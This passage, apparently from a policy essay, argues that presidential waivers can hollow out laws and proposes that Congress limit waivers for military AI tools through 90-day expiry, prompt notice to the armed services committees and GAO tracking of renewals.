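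But a president can also use waivers to defeat a law. Congress passed sanctions on Russia in September 2026 after a long debate, and War on the Rocks reports that Trump had already issued a waiver in Moscow's favour by the time its article appeared. For AI, Congress could make each waiver expire after 90 days, require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within a week, and have the GAO count renewals. Officials could easily defend a waiver for a jammer at a base under attack. If a targeting tool needed a fifth waiver in a row, the committees would have good reason to ask why it still hadn't been tested.
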